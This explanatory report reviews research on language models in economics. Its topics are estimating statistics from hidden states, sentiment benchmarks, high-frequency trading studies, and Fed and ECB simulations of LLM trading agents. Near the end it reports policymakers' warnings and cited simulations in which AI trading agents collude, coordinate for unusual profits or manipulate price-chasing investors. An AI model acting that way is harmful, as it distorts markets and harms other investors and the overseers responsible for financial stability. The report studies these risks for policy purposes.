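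Reasoning at length did not consistently make a language model's answers more accurate. Buckmann and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, with the ordinary model it is based on. QwQ-32B used a median of 1,767 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, compared with 8 for the ordinary model. A regression on the ordinary model's hidden states was more accurate than both models' answers on most statistics.

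The comparison slightly favours the regression over the written answers, because the regression learned from correct figures and the language model was given none. But even with only 50 examples, the regression was more accurate on nearly every statistic. A better test is whether hidden states add anything to the data an economist already has. The researchers deleted some figures and filled the gaps with standard statistical methods, first using only the other statistics and then adding a compressed version of the hidden states. For US counties, adding the hidden states cut the average error by 14%.

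For companies, a prompt containing little more than the company's name worked about as well as one that mentioned the statistic. The regression may therefore be estimating a company's assets from general traits such as its size and industry, with no stored figure to find, so the phrase "know more than they say" in the paper's title is a loose description of these results. Such estimates are still useful, but they will be least reliable for companies unlike others of their type.

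The fitted weights are also less reliable outside the data they were fitted to. When Buckmann and colleagues trained a model on every statistic except one and used it to estimate the missing one, it usually did worse than the written answers. When they added those written answers to the training data as rough substitutes for the missing figures, the model did better than the written answers, by about 0.07 on average. In another test, they trained on state-level US data and estimated figures for counties, which worked for most statistics, but for population the Llama models did worse than random guessing.

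All the statistics were public and dated from 2019 or 2022, before the models were released, so many may have been in the training text. That does no harm when filling gaps in old public data, but the results may not carry over to confidential data, which the researchers did not test, or to current conditions. If a factory closed after the model's training ended, the hidden state for its county would not change.

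### Sorting text by tone and direction

Economists also use language models to sort documents, for instance into good and bad news. *EcoFinBench* (Ahrens, Gorduza and McMahon, 2025) compares four kinds of method for this. Dictionary methods count words from fixed lists of positive and negative terms. Word-count models learn from examples which words matter, and topic models first group words that tend to occur together. Transformers are neural networks that take account of a word's context. The transformers tested were BERT and two versions of it adapted to finance, including FinBERT.

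The methods had to label four sets of text: sentences from financial news, by tone; tweets about finance, also by tone; draft policy statements from the US Federal Reserve, by whether interest rates would rise, fall or stay the same; and passages on inflation from the Fed's staff forecasts, by the direction of inflation. The scores are F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both false alarms and missed cases and give rare labels the same weight as common ones.

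| Method | News | Tweets | Policy drafts | Inflation forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 94.7 | 81.5 | 96.0 | 29.0 |
| Best word-count model | 87.1 | 77.7 | 96.4 | 42.1 |
| Best topic model | 63.7 | 26.4 | 77.7 | 30.6 |
| Dictionary with a simple rule | 23.0 | 29.6 | 63.3 | 15.3 |
| Always choosing the commonest label | 25.1 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 21.7 |

Ahrens and colleagues advise economists to stop using dictionaries as their default, and the results in the first three columns support this advice. On news, the simple dictionary rule did worse than giving every sentence the same label. Their further claim that dictionaries do badly on every dataset needs qualifying, because the top score on the inflation forecasts, 46.7, came from a model that combined dictionary counts with economic figures such as earlier forecasts of growth and unemployment.

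The results in the inflation column are weak evidence. The test set had only 28 passages, so a single passage changes accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. BERT models also cut off text after 512 tokens, and these passages were usually far longer.

Data leakage may have been a problem here too, because FinBERT's developers had trained it on part of the news dataset. It probably made little difference, since ordinary BERT scored 94.4 on the same sentences. A bigger concern is that the researchers kept only news sentences on which every annotator agreed, which removed the hard cases. They also left out generative models such as GPT, citing their running costs and the difficulty of reproducing their results, so the ranking can't guide a choice between FinBERT and a current language model.

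Giving each document a single label also hides mixed messages, since a report can be positive about jobs and negative about house prices. *All shocks are different* avoids this problem by scoring each topic separately, but a passage assigned to the wrong topic distorts the scores for both that topic and the correct one.

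## What does staff research show about automated trading, and what is known about AI agents?

A trading algorithm's mistakes can do more harm than a language model's misjudgement of inflation in a survey exercise, because the algorithm's orders move the prices that other traders respond to. Bank staff have studied high-frequency firms using records of real trades, but the records are from 2012 or a little earlier. The evidence on AI agents comes from simulations, and the most useful results so far are from other central banks.

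### One week of trading in four stocks

Benos and Sagade studied four large UK stocks over one randomly chosen week, using transaction reports that identify the buyer and seller in each trade. Firms had sent these reports to the UK regulator. HFT firms took part in about 27% of the trading.

Some of the firms traded mostly passively, posting prices and waiting for other traders to accept them, while others traded aggressively, accepting prices already posted. Benos and Sagade split the firms into two groups at the median. The passive group alternated between buying and selling and did not respond to price changes over the previous ten seconds, much as a market maker would. The aggressive group tended to buy repeatedly or sell repeatedly, and traded in the direction the price had just moved.

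The researchers then counted a price change as information about the stock's value if it lasted for 50 ticks (a tick is one trade or one update to the quoted prices), and as noise if it quickly reversed. In some cases HFT firms contributed about half of both the information and the noise, far more than their share of the trading. Their ratio of information to noise was on average 30% higher than other traders', though the difference was statistically significant for only some of the stocks.

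Benos and Sagade suggest that both results could arise because HFT firms usually want to end the day holding few or no shares. A firm that buys on good news in the morning may have to sell by the evening, and that sale moves the price even though it reflects no news. The firms may also overreact to news or react to meaningless signals. Benos and Sagade don't establish which explanation is right, and they warn against generalising from four stocks.

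### When fast traders move together

The second paper uses much more data. Benos and colleagues followed ten HFT firms in the 20 largest UK stocks from September to December 2012, and compared them with the ten largest investment banks. Every ten seconds, they measured each firm's order flow (its aggressive buying minus its aggressive selling). They tested whether one firm's order flow helped predict the others' over the next five minutes.

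High-frequency trading (HFT) firms tended to buy after another HFT firm bought, whereas banks tended to sell after another bank bought. Individual HFT firms were also much more likely than individual banks to trade many stocks in the same direction, possibly because some were exploiting gaps between the price of a share index and the prices of the stocks in it.

The link between HFT firms was statistically clear but small. The published coefficients imply that if all nine of a firm's rivals had bought one standard deviation more than usual throughout the previous five minutes, the firm's own order flow would have been only about 0.02 standard deviations higher as a direct result.

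Trading in the same direction at the same time isn't harmful in itself. Suppose a stock trades at £10 and several firms buy it at once, pushing the price to £10.02. If they bought because of good news, the stock is worth more and the price should stay up. If they bought for some other reason, sellers will notice that the stock is now expensive and push the price back to £10. A lasting price change therefore suggests that the firms acted on the same information, while a reversal suggests price pressure, meaning that the buying itself moved the price.

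To apply this test, Benos and colleagues counted the firms in each group that were mainly buying or mainly selling aggressively in each minute:

correlated trading = (number of buyers − number of sellers) / 2

The measure is 5 when all ten firms buy and −5 when all ten sell. The table shows how much the price changed, in standard deviations of one-minute returns, when the measure rose by one.

| Group | Same minute | Next five minutes | Total |
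|---|---|---|---|
| HFT firms | +0.252 | +0.018 | +0.270 |
| Investment banks | +0.201 | −0.068 | +0.133 |

About a third of the banks' effect disappeared within five minutes, while the HFT firms' effect grew slightly. Benos and colleagues conclude that the HFT firms were probably trading on the same, correct information.

That reading is reasonable, but there are several reasons for caution. With five-minute data, the banks' reversal was no longer statistically significant. The regression also included each group's order volume as a separate variable, and about 30% of the effect of HFT volume reversed. "Permanent" here means lasting five minutes, so price pressure that took an hour to fade would look like information. Some of the first-minute effect may also reflect price changes prompting trades, since Benos and Sagade had found that aggressive HFT firms buy just after a price has risen.

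Benos and colleagues describe the period they studied as relatively calm. They say only data from times of stress could show whether HFT firms make a crisis worse, as many people feared after the "Flash Crash" in US markets on 6 May 2010. The mortgage model raised the same difficulty, because good behaviour in familiar conditions is a poor guide to behaviour in unfamiliar ones. Both trading papers predate today's AI. The algorithms in them were programmed in advance, whereas a language model can read a news story and decide how to respond.

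### Project Logos

The Bank is now helping to study such agents through Project Logos, the simulation in which language models act as portfolio managers. Researchers will compare the models' decisions with those of agents that follow fixed rules. The BIS is concerned that financial firms' decisions could become more alike if they rely on the same AI systems. According to a BIS poster, the project's aims include finding out what drives correlated behaviour, whether stress amplifies it and whether interventions can change it.

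The rule-based agents provide a baseline, because investors who receive the same news will often trade alike whatever technology they use. Only correlation above that baseline would point to the language models as the cause. A simulation can also improve on the HFT research if its designers set the true value of each asset. They can then see directly whether correlated trading pushes prices away from that value, instead of inferring it from price reversals.

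The partners plan to produce a proof of concept and a report. In late August 2026, the BIS listed the project as ongoing and had posted no results on the project's page.

### A trading game at the Federal Reserve

The closest evidence on herding comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Hansen and Lee (2025). They tested four language models on a trading game that 32 finance professionals in London had played for an earlier study.

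In the game, an asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each can see the earlier trades and has a private signal about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. A market maker changes the price after each purchase or sale. Hansen and Lee count a trader as herding only if the trader would copy the majority whatever the private signal.

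The experiment had two main versions. In the first, the price fully reflects what earlier trades reveal, so traders always do best by following their own signals. In the second, the market maker doubts that there is any news and adjusts the price too slowly, so copying earlier traders can be the better choice.

| Decisions that followed the private signal | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
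| Price adjusts fully | 46% | 61% |
| Price adjusts slowly | 51% | 97% |

The models never herded in either version, though in the second, herding would have been more profitable over a third of the time.

Some of the models' apparent independence was a failure to learn from other traders. Their explanations show that in nearly two thirds of cases they worked out the asset's value from the signal alone, ignoring the information in earlier trades. They arrived at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. One model with a bad signal bought at 15.52 because it put the value at 30. But in this version of the game, a price of 15.52 already means that the asset has a 15.52% chance of being worth 100. A bad signal cuts that chance to about 7%, so the model paid roughly twice what the asset was worth on average.

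A firm using such a model would have good reason to correct this. Hansen and Lee did so by telling the models when copying was the best policy. In the slow-price version, the models then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Hansen and Lee describe this as herding under guidance to maximise profit, but models given only a general instruction to act as professional traders maximising their firm's profits behaved much as they had before.

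How the researchers presented the signals could also affect the models' decisions. When they used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, but the more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle the reversed colours. AI companies have long since replaced all four models, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

### A run on a fund at the European Central Bank

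Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, studied withdrawals from an investment fund. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them must choose whether to withdraw now or stay. Withdrawing pays 1. Staying pays

(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

W is the number of other investors who withdraw, and θ measures the strength of the economy. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, so each withdrawal leaves less for those who stay.

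If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 when nobody else withdraws but only 0.79 when all 29 other investors do. The break-even point is 20 withdrawals. An investor's best choice therefore depends on what they expect the others to do, as it does whenever θ is between 0.5 and a little over 0.76. Withdrawing is always best below that range, and staying is always best above it.

Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI investor. One used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of what each action pays and updates it after every round:

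new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

The other kind was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which read a description of the game and reasoned about it. Each of the 30 investors was a separate copy that couldn't communicate with the rest.

Both kinds of agent chose correctly when the economy was clearly weak or strong. In the middle range, the Q-learning agents all switched at the same value of θ from withdrawing to staying. Some language models withdrew while others stayed, because copies of the same model made different predictions about what the others would do.

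The researchers then added a risk of default, so that staying paid the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. This left the average payoff unchanged, so it should not affect an investor who cares only about averages. The language models did the calculation and behaved as before, but the Q-learning agents began to withdraw too often, even when the economy was strong.

The updating rule shows how this can happen. Suppose θ is 0.6, nobody else is withdrawing, and an agent has correctly learned that staying pays 1.2 on average. Two defaults in a row, which have a 16% chance, cut its estimate to 1.08 and then to 0.97, below the 1 that withdrawing always pays. The agent then withdraws except in occasional random experiments, so it collects little of the evidence that would correct its estimate. Its withdrawals also reduce what the others earn by staying, which makes them more likely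 to leave.

### Why the two studies differ

The Federal Reserve study by Hansen and Lee and the European Central Bank study found fairly similar behaviour in language models. In both, the models mostly calculated an expected value from the information they had and showed little sign of panic. The European Central Bank study also found run-like behaviour, which makes its results look more alarming, but this came mainly from Q-learning, which Hansen and Lee didn't test.

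The remaining differences come largely from the games. In the trading game, a trader's profit depends on the asset's value and the price paid, so a later trader's decision can't hurt someone who has already bought. In the fund, every withdrawal hurts those who stay, and fear of a run can be enough to cause one. The players' information also matters. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a private signal, while Anand and colleagues at first told all their investors the same thing. When Anand and colleagues instead gave each investor a slightly different private reading of θ, the language models agreed more about what others would do and behaved much as theory predicts. With the settings above, the theoretical threshold for withdrawing is about 0.57.

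Hansen and Lee's definition of herding also leaves out the case that most worries regulators. If 100 firms give the same news to copies of the same model, and each copy follows its own identical signal to sell, all 100 firms will sell at once, but the definition doesn't count this as herding. Hansen and Lee acknowledge the danger of firms relying on similar models but leave it to other research.

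The fund experiment comes closer to that case, since it used 30 copies of one model with the same information. Their choices matched when the right choice was obvious and differed when it depended on predicting what others would do. Shared technology therefore doesn't guarantee identical behaviour, although a one-decision game using a single model is limited evidence of how a market would behave.

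### What policymakers have warned about

The Bank's officials have mostly warned about this wider kind of correlation, and their warnings are judgements, not experimental findings.

In *Monsters in the deep?* (May 2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, considered two ways in which firms using AI models could threaten financial stability. He argued that trading algorithms need internal limits and a kill switch, and that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simple one is responsible for any harm the difference causes. Global Trading noted, in a piece of the same title, that this was his personal view. In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, though he named herding as a possible future one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

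Parliament's Treasury Committee thought the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden rejected this in a letter that lawmakers published in April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). She pointed to the Bank's simulations and its work with other countries on how AI agents might affect trading.

In her June speech, Breeden said that trading firms still seemed to use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. She doubted that a person could realistically oversee every action an agent takes. She raised the possibility of building public policy goals into agents' objectives, and of guardrails that could limit or stop trading across a whole market. The Bank and the FCA also survey firms about their use of AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence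 in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a round that added questions about generative AI.

Such guardrails would protect the market from a faulty algorithm's orders by stopping the algorithm, but if many firms switch off passive algorithms at the same time, sellers may find no buyers. A simulation could test for this before regulators have to rely on the guardrails.

The warnings grew broader in November 2026. Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price much), according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). The FPC also warned that month of greater volatility and pressure on liquidity, after considering what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's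 *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The FPC's assessment carries more authority than Hall's speech because it is the view of a committee rather than of one member.

The evidence behind these warnings is uneven. On correlated selling, the research on Q-learning agents shows that a run can arise without human panic, but the research on HFT firms shows that automated traders can also trade in the same direction for good reasons.

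Some simulations suggest that AI traders could collude. Hansen and Lee cite work by Dou and colleagues in which trading algorithms learned to coordinate and earn unusually high profits. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes newer research in which well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who chase rising prices. Collusion is a different problem from herding, and Hansen and Lee's results don't show that the risk of it is low.

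The warning about liquidity is the hardest to assess. Benos and Sagade found that both passive and aggressive HFT firms accounted for a larger share of trading when prices were more volatile. But the finding comes from one ordinary week, so it does not show that passive firms would keep posting prices during a crash, or that AI agents would.
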